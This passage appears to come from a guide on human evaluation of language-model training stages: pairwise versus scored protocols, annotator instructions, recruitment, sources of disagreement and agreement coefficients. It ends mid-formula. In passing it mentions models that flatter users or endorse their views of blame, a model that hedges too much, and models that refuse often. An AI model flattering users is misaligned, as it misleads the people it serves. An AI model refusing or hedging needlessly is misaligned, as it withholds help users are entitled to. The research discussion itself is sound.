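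Wang and colleagues also had annotators write a reason for each preference, and Watts and colleagues recorded spoken reasons. These reasons help a developer find annotators who have misunderstood the task. They are weaker evidence of why someone chose a response, since people can choose on a first impression and find a good reason afterwards.

### Scores, rankings and separate criteria

Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rate the overall quality of each InstructGPT response from 1 to 7. An average that rises from 3 to 5 shows that a stage improved the responses and left room for improvement, neither of which a win rate can show.

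Scores depend on how each person uses the scale. Suppose one annotator would give stage A's response a 5 and stage B's a 6, while a stricter one would give them a 3 and a 4. If the first annotator scores only A's response and the second only B's, A gets a 5 and B gets a 4, so A appears better even though both annotators prefer B. Having the same people score both stages prevents this.

The InstructGPT annotators scored each response individually, then ranked all the responses to the same prompt. The researchers encouraged them to give similar responses the same rank. To collect training data, the team showed 4 to 9 responses per prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. A developer with five checkpoints could compare all ten pairs with one ranking per prompt.

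Comparisons from one ranking are not independent. If an annotator misreads one of nine responses and puts it last, up to eight comparisons are wrong. Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem in training, where their reward model overfitted when they treated the comparisons as unrelated examples. An evaluation that counts a ranking of nine responses as 36 separate judgments will make its result look more certain than it is.

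Asking annotators about separate criteria helps show what changed between training stages. The InstructGPT form had yes/no questions, such as whether a response failed to follow the instruction, made up information, or gave harmful advice. On tasks such as summarisation, where the response should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 41 percent. Annotators might have preferred InstructGPT for its tone alone, so an overall preference would not have shown that it made up less information.

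Annotators need to be able to answer each question from what is on the screen. The InstructGPT researchers at first asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the response. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Narrow questions can produce good agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators checked whether a response committed one particular violation, and pairs of annotators gave the same answer in 88.9 percent of 90 cases. But narrower faults occur less often, and for most of the InstructGPT questions they were too rare to reveal a significant difference between models.

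A dull or incomplete response can also pass every check. And if responses from one stage contain fewer made-up facts but ignore more instructions, the developer has to decide how much each fault matters. Watts and colleagues used a points system in which annotators first checked for gibberish, which got the lowest score. Any other response could earn two points for its language, two for doing the task and one for containing no made-up information. Under these weights, a fluent response that does the task but contains a made-up fact gets 4 out of 5, the same as a fluent and accurate response that does only part of the task. Another developer might reasonably score the accurate one higher.

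### The same responses under two protocols

Scoring responses one at a time and comparing them in pairs can lead to different verdicts. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small SFT model. Annotators scored single responses from 1 to 7 and, independently of those scores, compared pairs of the same responses, with ties allowed. The researchers converted the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4 and equal scores made a tie. Over 500 pairs, the two methods gave the same verdict 40.6 percent of the time. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of wins and ties would have matched about 33 percent of the time.

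Most of the mismatches were pairs that tied under one method and had a winner under the other. The two methods produced opposite winners in 14.2 percent of all pairs, and when both produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. Scores led to ties in 41 percent of pairs, compared with 31 percent for direct comparisons. One likely reason is that annotators gave about 80 percent of responses a score above 4, and many of them a perfect 7, which left much of the scale unused.

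Annotators also disagree when they use the same protocol. The researchers compared a fourth annotator's pairwise choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. If we apply the same half-credit rule to scores and comparisons, their agreement is about 63 percent. The two figures use different sets of labels, so this is only a rough check, but ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the mismatch between scores and comparisons.

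The paper's second experiment is more worrying for anyone comparing training methods, because which method did better depended on whether annotators compared responses or scored them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its pairwise choices. For each of 553 new instructions, they used each reward model to select the best of 64 Alpaca responses. Annotators then judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In pairwise comparisons, ordinary Alpaca responses won 33.9 percent of the time, those selected by the score-trained reward model 39.2 percent, and those selected by the comparison-trained one 45.1 percent. When annotators scored the responses instead, the score-trained model's selections improved on ordinary Alpaca by 5 points and the comparison-trained model's by 4.3.

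With 553 instructions, the score-trained version's 0.7-point lead is weak evidence that it is better. But the other version's lead of almost six points disappeared when the researchers changed the form, and a lead of that size could decide which method a developer adopts.

It isn't clear why. In one example, annotators comparing two responses preferred the one with more information and found the other dull, while annotators giving scores marked down the denser response for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with dense responses doing better on scores and accurate ones doing better in comparisons, so neither pattern is reliable.

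Wang and colleagues found a much closer match. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores, on a five-point scale, correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference. However, their annotators scored both responses and stated a preference in the same task, and people tend to stay consistent with an answer they have just given. Asking different annotators for the scores and the preferences would be a stronger check.

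The same data suggest that comparisons can distinguish between responses that receive equal scores. When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. Some of these preferences must be due to chance, because the form had no option for a tie. If three annotators each pick one response as "slightly better" at random, all three will pick the same one a quarter of the time. The chance of agreement is higher for pairs with four or five annotators, because the researchers kept only the three most similar answers.

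Cleaner evidence that comparisons produce a steadier order than scores comes from outside text evaluation. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Each expert scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of them, on composition, brush technique and three other dimensions. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured how well the rankings matched, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Rankings from comparisons reached 0.795, and rankings from scores reached 0.697. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave 3,750 scores, but the advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

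Comparisons alone could not show how good the paintings were. The top painting in a category might be excellent or just the best of a poor group, and positions in different categories could not be compared directly. Zhao and colleagues therefore converted the rankings to the 1–5 scale, using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as reference points. A developer could convert rankings of model responses in a similar way, using a few responses whose quality is well established.

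Comparing translations side by side can help annotators mark errors more consistently. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation under all three methods. For Chinese to English, annotators marked errors shared by two translations consistently 27 percent of the time when they saw the translations separately and 67 percent when they saw them together. Marking a shared error in only one translation creates a false difference between the two. Ties rose from 7 percent of pairs with separate error marking to 17 percent with side-by-side marking.

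Song and colleagues found that choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors in each translation separately. All three methods they tested agreed on the better system in nine of ten pairs. For two Chinese–English pairs, the simple choice found a statistically reliable difference where separate marking did not. For one English–German pair, only separate marking found a reliable difference, because annotators making the simple choice often declared a tie. Comparisons are therefore not always more sensitive. The researchers collected the separate markings in 2023, a year before the other judgments, so some of the differences may reflect changes in the annotators.

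Side-by-side reading also draws attention to differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found this effect in model judges. Surface features that a judge was biased towards changed its verdict in about 35 percent of pairwise comparisons but only 9 percent of absolute scores. The study did not test human annotators, who may be harder to distract.

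A pairwise choice is usually the best main measure for comparing two successive training stages, because the differences between them are often small. The developer should add a "both fail" option and a few yes/no questions about faults that matter to users. If stage B beats stage A 65 percent of the time and both fail on 40 percent of prompts, B may be an improvement but still not be ready for release.

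### Telling annotators what "better" means

Annotators who receive no criteria will choose their own. The InstructGPT instructions asked annotators to judge whether a response was helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each criterion with examples. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble. A truthful response corrects a false premise, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a reply that the reasons are unclear would be wrong.

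Annotators need a rule for cases where the criteria conflict. In the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness normally came before helpfulness. Annotators were to prefer the more helpful response only if it was much more helpful and just slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law or loan applications. When two similarly helpful responses were untruthful or harmful in different ways, annotators had to consider which was more likely to hurt the user, and declare a tie if that was unclear.

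Under this rule, if a user wants a slogan for a bakery, annotators prefer a lively response that exaggerates slightly to an accurate but useless one. If the user wants advice on a medicine, they prefer an accurate response to a more useful one that gets a detail of the dose slightly wrong.

When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues had asked annotators to prioritize helpfulness. An annotator following that instruction could have preferred the more useful response in both examples. For the final evaluation, the researchers prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness because they cared most about those qualities. They had not done so in training because it would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse a request.

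The final win rates therefore measure how well the models met a somewhat different goal from the one the RLHF training annotators had worked towards. This has the advantage of making the test less dependent on the training signal. But if a stage loses under the new priorities, the cause could be the training method or the instructions behind its training data. A developer can separate the two by having annotators judge a sample of the same pairs under both sets of instructions.

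The choice of rule matters most on prompts where the criteria conflict. Both sets of instructions will usually produce the same winner on a request to rewrite an email, but a model that often refuses may lose under the first set and win under the second when a request could cause harm. Developers should report win rates on such prompts separately, along with the instructions.

Even with good instructions, annotators have to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to infer the intention behind each prompt and skip the very unclear ones. The person who wrote the prompt would know the intention, but might favour a response that flatters or agrees with them. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the responses.

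### Hiding the models and shuffling the order

An annotator who knows which response comes from the new checkpoint may favour it, or look harder for its faults. Hiding the model names is easy, but the text can still reveal which model wrote it. Anyone who has seen a few examples can recognise a base model that continues the prompt instead of answering it. The speed of a reply can also affect judgments, and Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too fast. Showing both finished responses together avoids this effect of speed.

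The order of the responses can also matter. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response people read last may make a stronger impression, but they note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second response also leads by a similar margin in the individual helpfulness scores, which fits the latter explanation, although annotators could see both responses when they scored them.

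If position caused the whole gap, a developer who always showed the new checkpoint second would measure a win rate of about 52.6 percent for it against an equally good old checkpoint, counting each tie as half a win. This effect is small, but differences between training stages can be small too.

Watts and colleagues controlled for position by showing each model's response first and second equally often. They also repeated 10 percent of the pairs with the responses swapped, and annotators were consistent on more than 90 percent of the repeats. The inconsistent judgments include ordinary changes of mind as well as position effects. To separate the two, a developer would also need to repeat some pairs in the original order.

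Model judges can be much more sensitive to order. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions (72 percent). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 59 percent, which was not significantly different from an even split. A developer who replaces people with a model judge has to measure this effect again for that judge.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used two useful checks in a study where people rated how similar two responses were. Annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, and none of their ratings changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. They also saw some pairs of identical responses, to test whether they were paying attention. In a preference evaluation, the correct answer for identical responses is a tie. If the form doesn't allow ties, the choices on these pairs show whether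 annotators favor the first or the second position.

### When people know which model they are using

Users who try a new model in a product often know what it is, and this affects how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first read a page that gave a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a stronger model than the one they would use for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Everyone then used their model for three tasks: creating an image to match a target, drafting a message for a job application, and inventing funny acronyms.

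Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The description of the model made no difference to the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used. GPT-5 scored the work, and human raters checked a subset of its scores. Changes in people's impressions were related to whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but not to how well they did on the tasks.

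Expectations also changed how people wrote to the model. On the acronym task, people who believed they had a stronger model sent more, shorter messages, while those who expected a weaker model wrote longer messages and collaborated with it more. In a live test, groups with different expectations will therefore write different prompts, so the developer will be comparing responses to different conversations.

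Morabito and colleagues conclude that user evaluations, including the preference data behind public leaderboards, reflect expectations at least as much as the model. Their experiment doesn't support this for blind comparisons, because each participant used one model, believed they knew which it was, and rated their overall impression of it. Someone choosing between two unlabelled responses isn't told which model wrote which. The finding applies much more directly to a trial in which users know they have the new version. A developer can measure the effect of that knowledge by announcing the update to only half of the people who receive it.

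## Who judges, and why annotators disagree

Annotators who read carefully and follow the same instructions still choose different responses. This is partly because of who they are, and the developer decides whom to recruit.

### Recruiting annotators

Crowd workers do short tasks through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. A developer can hire hundreds of them from many backgrounds, and they can say which of two replies they find clearer or more useful. They are less reliable when a judgment takes specialist knowledge or more time than the pay covers. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 responses for how well an AI assistant supported the user's agency. Each worker's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When the researchers read cases in which the workers and a model judge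 disagreed, they tended to side with the model judge. The researchers suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time.

Trained contractors stay with a project longer and can learn detailed rules. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, and kept the team small so that the researchers could answer questions in a shared chat room. To screen candidates, the researchers had them flag sensitive text and rank model responses, then compared the answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75 percent agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Such a team applies the researchers' standard well but does not represent the public. The contractors were mostly English-speaking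 people in the United States and Southeast Asia, and the test had favoured those who already agreed with the researchers.

Domain experts can check content that other annotators have to take on trust. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compares experts with Mechanical Turk workers who rated the same summaries in SummEval, a public dataset. On the same kind of scale, agreement among the experts was 0.80 on whether a summary was consistent with its source, 0.59 on fluency and 0.40 on relevance. Agreement between experts and crowd workers was at most 0.25.

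Expertise helps much less when the question is vague. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts annotated 200 conversations in which one person supported another. They agreed well (0.76) on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's experiences, since a question is easy to spot, but poorly (0.29) on whether a reply communicated an understanding of those experiences. People wrote these conversations, but a developer who asks experts whether a model "understands" its users should expect poor agreement too.

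Actual users know what they meant by a prompt, which other annotators have to infer. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may miss a mistake in the reply. They may also reward flattery, as users of the GPT-4o update did. A developer with no users yet can recruit people to write their own prompts and judge the replies.

### When the training annotators also judge the result

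RLHF adjusts a model to suit the people who supplied its preference data. If the same people then evaluate it, the model has an advantage that it may not have with anyone else. Suppose 70 percent of a developer's annotators like bulleted lists but only half of its users do, and RLHF changes the model only by teaching it to write lists. The new model will win about 70 percent of comparisons against the SFT checkpoint when the training annotators judge, and about 50 percent when users do.

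Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators, whose judgments they did not use for training. These held-out annotators came from the same vendors but took no screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5 percent among the training annotators. Their higher agreement doesn't mean that they judged better, because people also agree more when the pairs are easier to compare or when they share a habit such as picking the longer reply.

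The held-out annotators ranked the models much as the training annotators did, and put every InstructGPT model far ahead of the GPT-3 baselines. The improvement therefore did not come only from fitting the tastes of the 40 people who supplied the data.

The researchers also divided their training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups 72.4 percent of the time, and the choices of annotators in the group left out 69.6 percent of the time. So a small part of what a reward model learns is specific to the annotators whose choices it was trained on. That hardly matters when annotators prefer one model to another 85 percent of the time, but it could matter when two checkpoints are nearly tied.

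Ouyang and colleagues call their held-out test preliminary. Contractors from the same two vendors may have similar preferences, and the researchers' instructions can also lead annotators to prefer the same things. The team told annotators to reward responses that admit uncertainty, and suspects this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much on simple questions. New annotators given the same instruction would also reward the hedging. A stronger test would recruit annotators from a different source, ask at least some of them only which response they would rather receive, and report the win rate from their judgments separately.

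### Why two people choose differently

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied annotator disagreement in two datasets of mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs, and the researchers inferred preferences from the difference in scores. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had a strong preference. 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

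The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and listed ten causes. One pair can have several, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
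| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model can or cannot do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up content | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from people's preferences rather than annotation mistakes. The table supports this only in part, because it depends on the researchers' reading of each pair. They could see that one response was much longer than the other, but that may not be what divided the annotators, since pairs on which everyone agrees also differ in length.

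For someone comparing training stages, seven sources of disagreement are worth separating, because they call for different responses.

An ambiguous prompt can divide annotators who would otherwise agree. One HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduces itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Each is a sensible reply to one reading of the request. In the InstructGPT test data, 7.9 percent of prompts were labeled "intent unclear". If two checkpoints tend to answer different readings of such prompts, part of the win rate will measure how annotators understood the prompts.

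Annotators sometimes disagree because the responses are almost equally good, as with two polite emails that move a meeting to Thursday in slightly different words. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that language model judges agreed least when comparing two versions of the same model, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, and most on pairs with a wider gap, such as Gemini 3 Pro and the small Gemma 3 4B. This is only indirect evidence about people. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) describe a pilot in which human annotators struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The researchers concluded that a forced choice added noise and reduced agreement, so they asked for a yes/no judgment of each reply instead. Two successive checkpoints are often this close, so low agreement is likely even between careful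 annotators.

People can also see the same qualities in two responses and weigh them differently. A MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators can agree that the first is more thorough and the second is quicker to read, yet prefer different responses. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people chose between the responses in 23 pairs and then answered questions about particular attributes. Agreement on the overall choice fell as low as 40 percent for some pairs, while agreement on the attributes never fell below 58 percent. *JudgeProfile* selected 21 of the pairs because model judges disagreed about them, so the result shows that people can disagree in this way but not how often they do.

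### Values and backgrounds

Annotators disagree about values as well as length. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their introductory example is the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", with one response that offers comfort through the user's faith and another that says healing takes time. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose from four responses to each, some of which the researchers had written or edited to express opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers leaning in each direction, so knowing an annotator's nationality is a poor substitute for asking what that person prefers.

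The same study gives one reason an evaluation might never reveal such differences. When the researchers sampled four responses from one model, most sets contained no response that expressed traditional values, so an annotator who would have preferred one could not choose it. If both checkpoints offer only secular comfort, religious and secular annotators may agree about which response is better written, and the developer could wrongly conclude that both groups want the same thing.

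The choice of annotators can change how models rank. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who held conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. Compared with the overall ranking, Palm 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. No model had majority support. Even the most popular model among US participants was their first choice only 45 percent of the time, when they were choosing from at most four responses.

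In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, a later and larger study, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the UK and the US. Rankings varied more with age than with political affiliation or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so benefits if developers believe that recruitment matters.

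In both projects the participants chose their own topics, which makes these shifts harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues found that older people asked more about elections and travel. They also found that Zephyr 7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects and much lower in ordinary ones, while the reverse was true of Claude 2. A difference between groups can therefore come from what they asked about. But topic doesn't explain all the disagreement, because people also disagreed when their prompts were practically identical. One such set of prompts, on whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

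Other studies have found little difference between groups. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) reports that 66.8 percent of the time, people preferred responses that the researchers had revised to reduce risks. Location, language and experience had no significant effect on that overall preference. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, Australian and British participants tended to favour DeepSeek Chat and Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, but age and gender did not significantly change the models' ranking. These results are compatible with those of the studies that found larger differences. Most people can agree that a response is less harmful, and people of different ages have few reasons to disagree about marketing slogans. Backgrounds matter most when the two responses differ on something the groups disagree about, so a developer should check for group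 differences with prompts chosen to reveal them.

### Thresholds, expertise and carelessness

Some annotators need to see a larger difference than others before they name a winner. Given two correct pancake recipes, one of which also explains how to store leftovers, one person will declare a tie and another will choose the longer recipe. In the comparisons that Petrova and colleagues collected, people aged 18 to 34 declared ties 9.7 percent of the time and people aged 55 and over 12.5 percent. The tie rate varied far more by question than by age, with ties making up 10 percent of judgments about the overall winner and 65 percent of those about trust, ethics and safety, perhaps because most everyday conversations reveal little about those qualities.

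If the developer discards ties instead of counting each as half a win, these thresholds can change the score even when annotators have the same preferences. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, and both clearly prefer stage B in 40 and stage A in 20. The first annotator calls the remaining 40 pairs ties, which gives B a win rate of 67 percent after those pairs are discarded. The second splits them evenly between the two stages, which gives B 60 percent.

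Annotators disagree when only some of them have the expertise to spot an error. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one response confidently recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. An annotator who has studied number theory will reject this response, while another may be impressed by the explanation.

If no annotator has the relevant expertise, they may all agree and all miss the problem. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both versions were comforting, but the friend was more likely to endorse the writer's view of who was to blame, and the therapist was more likely to offer another interpretation. Annotators without clinical training rated the two as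 similarly helpful and desirable. By majority vote, they caught only 60 percent of the endorsements that two clinically trained annotators both identified.

If a training stage made a model behave less like the therapist and more like the friend, the change could therefore go unnoticed in a comparison by ordinary annotators. Chi and colleagues studied single responses and did not follow the people who might receive them, so they did not show that the endorsements do harm. But a developer who wants to know whether a stage made them more common needs annotators who can recognise them.

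Carelessness is the simplest source of disagreement. An annotator who prefers a random, irrelevant reply to a sensible answer probably didn't read either one. If one in ten judgments is random, a true win rate of 65 percent falls to 63.5, because random choices pull the result towards 50. Petrova and colleagues used a language model to detect one-word messages, repeated text and other signs of low effort, and they removed anyone who received three warnings, which was less than 1.6 percent of participants. *HumanAgencyBench* also used attention checks and still found low agreement, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most disagreement among annotators who pass such checks.

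### Telling the sources apart

A developer who collects only one judgment per pair cannot tell why annotators disagree. Ouyang and colleagues did this for most of their comparisons to save money, and they acknowledged that several judgments per pair would have shown where their contractors disagreed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation from random variation. According to the review, the sources of disagreement also interact. For instance, people from different groups may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently.

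Showing annotators some pairs twice helps separate random lapses from lasting differences in preference. If two people had the same preferences and differed only through occasional lapses, they would agree with each other about as often as each agreed with their own earlier answers. If annotators repeat their own choice 90 percent of the time but match each other only 70 percent of the time, the 20-point gap reflects real differences between them. If both figures are 70 percent, the likely causes of disagreement are inattention and nearly equal responses. The repeats should come days later, because annotators who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are.

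Written reasons help explain lasting disagreements between annotators. If one annotator writes "it should have acted as the server" and another writes "good description of the server", the prompt was ambiguous. If one writes "more complete" and the other "too long", they agree about the responses but disagree about what matters. Reasons take time to write, so the developer may want them for only some of the pairs. In Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 44 percent of annotations include a written reason, and more than 2,500 items have judgments from at least ten people each.

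Items with known answers detect carelessness and missing expertise. Subasic and colleagues mixed two kinds into their evaluation of chat replies: random replies and paraphrases of a professional writer's reply. As expected, annotators rated the random replies lowest and the paraphrases highest. A developer can add a third kind, a fluent response with one factual error from the relevant field. An annotator who rejects the random replies and accepts the error is paying attention but lacks expertise. The known answer has to be a matter of fact. If the developer removes everyone who prefers the "wrong" length or tone, the remaining annotators will agree with each other because the developer kept only people who share a preference.

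The last check compares agreement within groups to agreement between them. MultiPref allows this comparison because, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, two of the four annotators for each pair have a graduate degree in the relevant field and two are ordinary crowd workers. If experts agree with each other 80 percent of the time, and crowd workers do the same, but an expert agrees with a crowd worker only 60 percent of the time, the two groups must be applying different standards. If all three figures are 70 percent, the degree makes no visible difference.

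Both within-group figures are necessary. *Rating Roulette* interprets the low agreement between experts and crowd workers on SummEval as evidence of conflicting criteria, but careless crowd workers would also agree poorly with the experts. A gap between two groups of 100 people may also be due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the leading models' scores varied so much that any of about ten could come out well.

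### What to fix and what to keep

Better instructions can remove disagreement that comes from the task itself. The developer can state which reading of a prompt to use, or let annotators mark the prompt as unclear. Examples can show how large a difference must be before it counts as a win. Instructions can also settle some conflicts between criteria, as InstructGPT's did, if the developer has a policy for resolving them.

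Longer instructions may not make annotators more consistent. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which added detail did not improve consistency because crowd workers tended not to read complex guidelines. Changing the question can work better, as it did when Subasic and colleagues replaced a comparison with a yes/no judgment. Instructions also can't replace expertise, so if annotators lack the necessary knowledge, of number theory for example, the task needs different annotators. Persistent carelessness is a reason to discard an annotator's judgments.

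When annotators disagree because the responses are nearly equal, the disagreement suggests that the training stage made little difference on those prompts. The developer should report that instead of pressing annotators to pick a winner.

Differences in values and taste are also worth keeping. Suppose stage B writes shorter answers than stage A, and 60 percent of annotators prefer them. If the developer adds an instruction to prefer the shorter answer, agreement and B's win rate will both rise to nearly 100 percent. But 40 percent of users will still dislike the change, and the evaluation will no longer show it. The developer could have learned from the original split that some users would want a setting for longer answers.

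A majority vote hides the same information, and it can hide some groups' preferences more than others'. Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels choosing a model for everyone. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that did well on average across the US sample, but non-white participants were worse off than when a representative panel chose. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that annotators from a minority group might deserve extra weight when the text mainly affects that group. Whether to give them extra weight is a decision about whom the model should serve, and a developer can make it openly only if the separate judgments have been kept.

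### Annotators who use language models

Some annotators may pass the work to a chatbot. A few InstructGPT annotators had already used a translation service to judge simple prompts in languages they didn't speak. But an annotator who pastes two responses into a language model and clicks on its choice has replaced human judgment with a model's, and the developer doesn't know which model it was or how the annotator prompted it.

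Kirk and colleagues discouraged their participants from submitting answers written by a language model. This may reduce the practice, but it doesn't show how many people do it anyway. Rates measured in writing tasks would also be a poor guide, since annotators choose a response with one click and using a model would save them less typing. A developer who wants to know the rate has to measure it in their own panel.

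The usual quality checks may favor annotators who secretly use a language model. In *HumanAgencyBench*, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while a typical worker agreed with the average of the other workers at only 0.32. If the developer keeps the annotators who agree most with the rest, those relying on such a model are therefore more likely to stay. These annotators will probably also pass simple attention checks, because a language model can easily tell a sensible reply from a random one.

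Pairs on which people and model judges usually differ are more useful for detecting chatbot use. If an annotator sides with the model judges on nearly all of them, the developer has grounds for suspicion, though some people do share a model's preferences. Written reasons offer more evidence, because the annotation software can record whether the annotator typed or pasted them, and several people using the same chatbot may submit similar ones. Very fast judgments of long responses are also suspicious, but they could equally mean that the annotator didn't read the responses. It is safer to exclude someone based on several of these signs than on one.

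The effect on a comparison depends on how far the models' preferences differ from people's. In the evaluation by Weng and colleagues, model judges chose the later checkpoint 6 to 11 percentage points more often than people did. If a fifth of the human judgments had come from those model judges, the later checkpoint's win rate would have risen by one or two points. The error would be larger if more of the judgments came from models, or if a training stage got its reward from a similar model.

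Consulting a chatbot would also change when annotators disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that model judges consistently name a winner even on pairs that divide people. For example, when one response asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request and the other guesses, human annotators may split evenly while a model judge keeps choosing the same response. Ten annotators who consult the same chatbot would then appear to reach a clear consensus.

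## Measuring agreement between annotators

When several annotators judge the same pairs of responses, the simplest measure of how often they agree is percentage agreement, the share of response pairs on which two annotators give the same judgment. With more than two annotators, researchers usually average this share over every possible pairing of annotators. If four out of five annotators prefer stage B's response, six of the ten pairings match, so agreement on that pair of responses is 60 percent.

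Percentage agreement depends on how many options the form has. Two people who click at random will match half the time on a forced choice, a third of the time if there is also a tie option, and about 14 percent of the time on a seven-point scale. Statisticians have therefore proposed coefficients that correct for chance. For all of them, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is supposed to mean agreement no better than chance. But their definitions of chance differ, so they can give very different values for the same judgments.

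### The same 100 pairs under kappa and AC1

Suppose two annotators compare an earlier and a later training stage on 100 prompts, with no ties allowed:

| | Second annotator prefers later stage | Second annotator prefers earlier stage |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator prefers later stage | 80 | 9 |
| First annotator prefers earlier stage | 9 | 2 |

They agree on 82 pairs. Cohen's kappa, the best-known coefficient for two annotators, is

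$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For Cohen, chance means that each annotator picks the later stage as often as they really did, but their choices on any given pair are unrelated. Both annotators picked the later stage 89 times, so p_e = 0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11, or about 0.804. The observed 0.82 is barely higher, and kappa is about 0.08.

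Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but for two options the chance term is

$$p_e = 2p(1-p)$$

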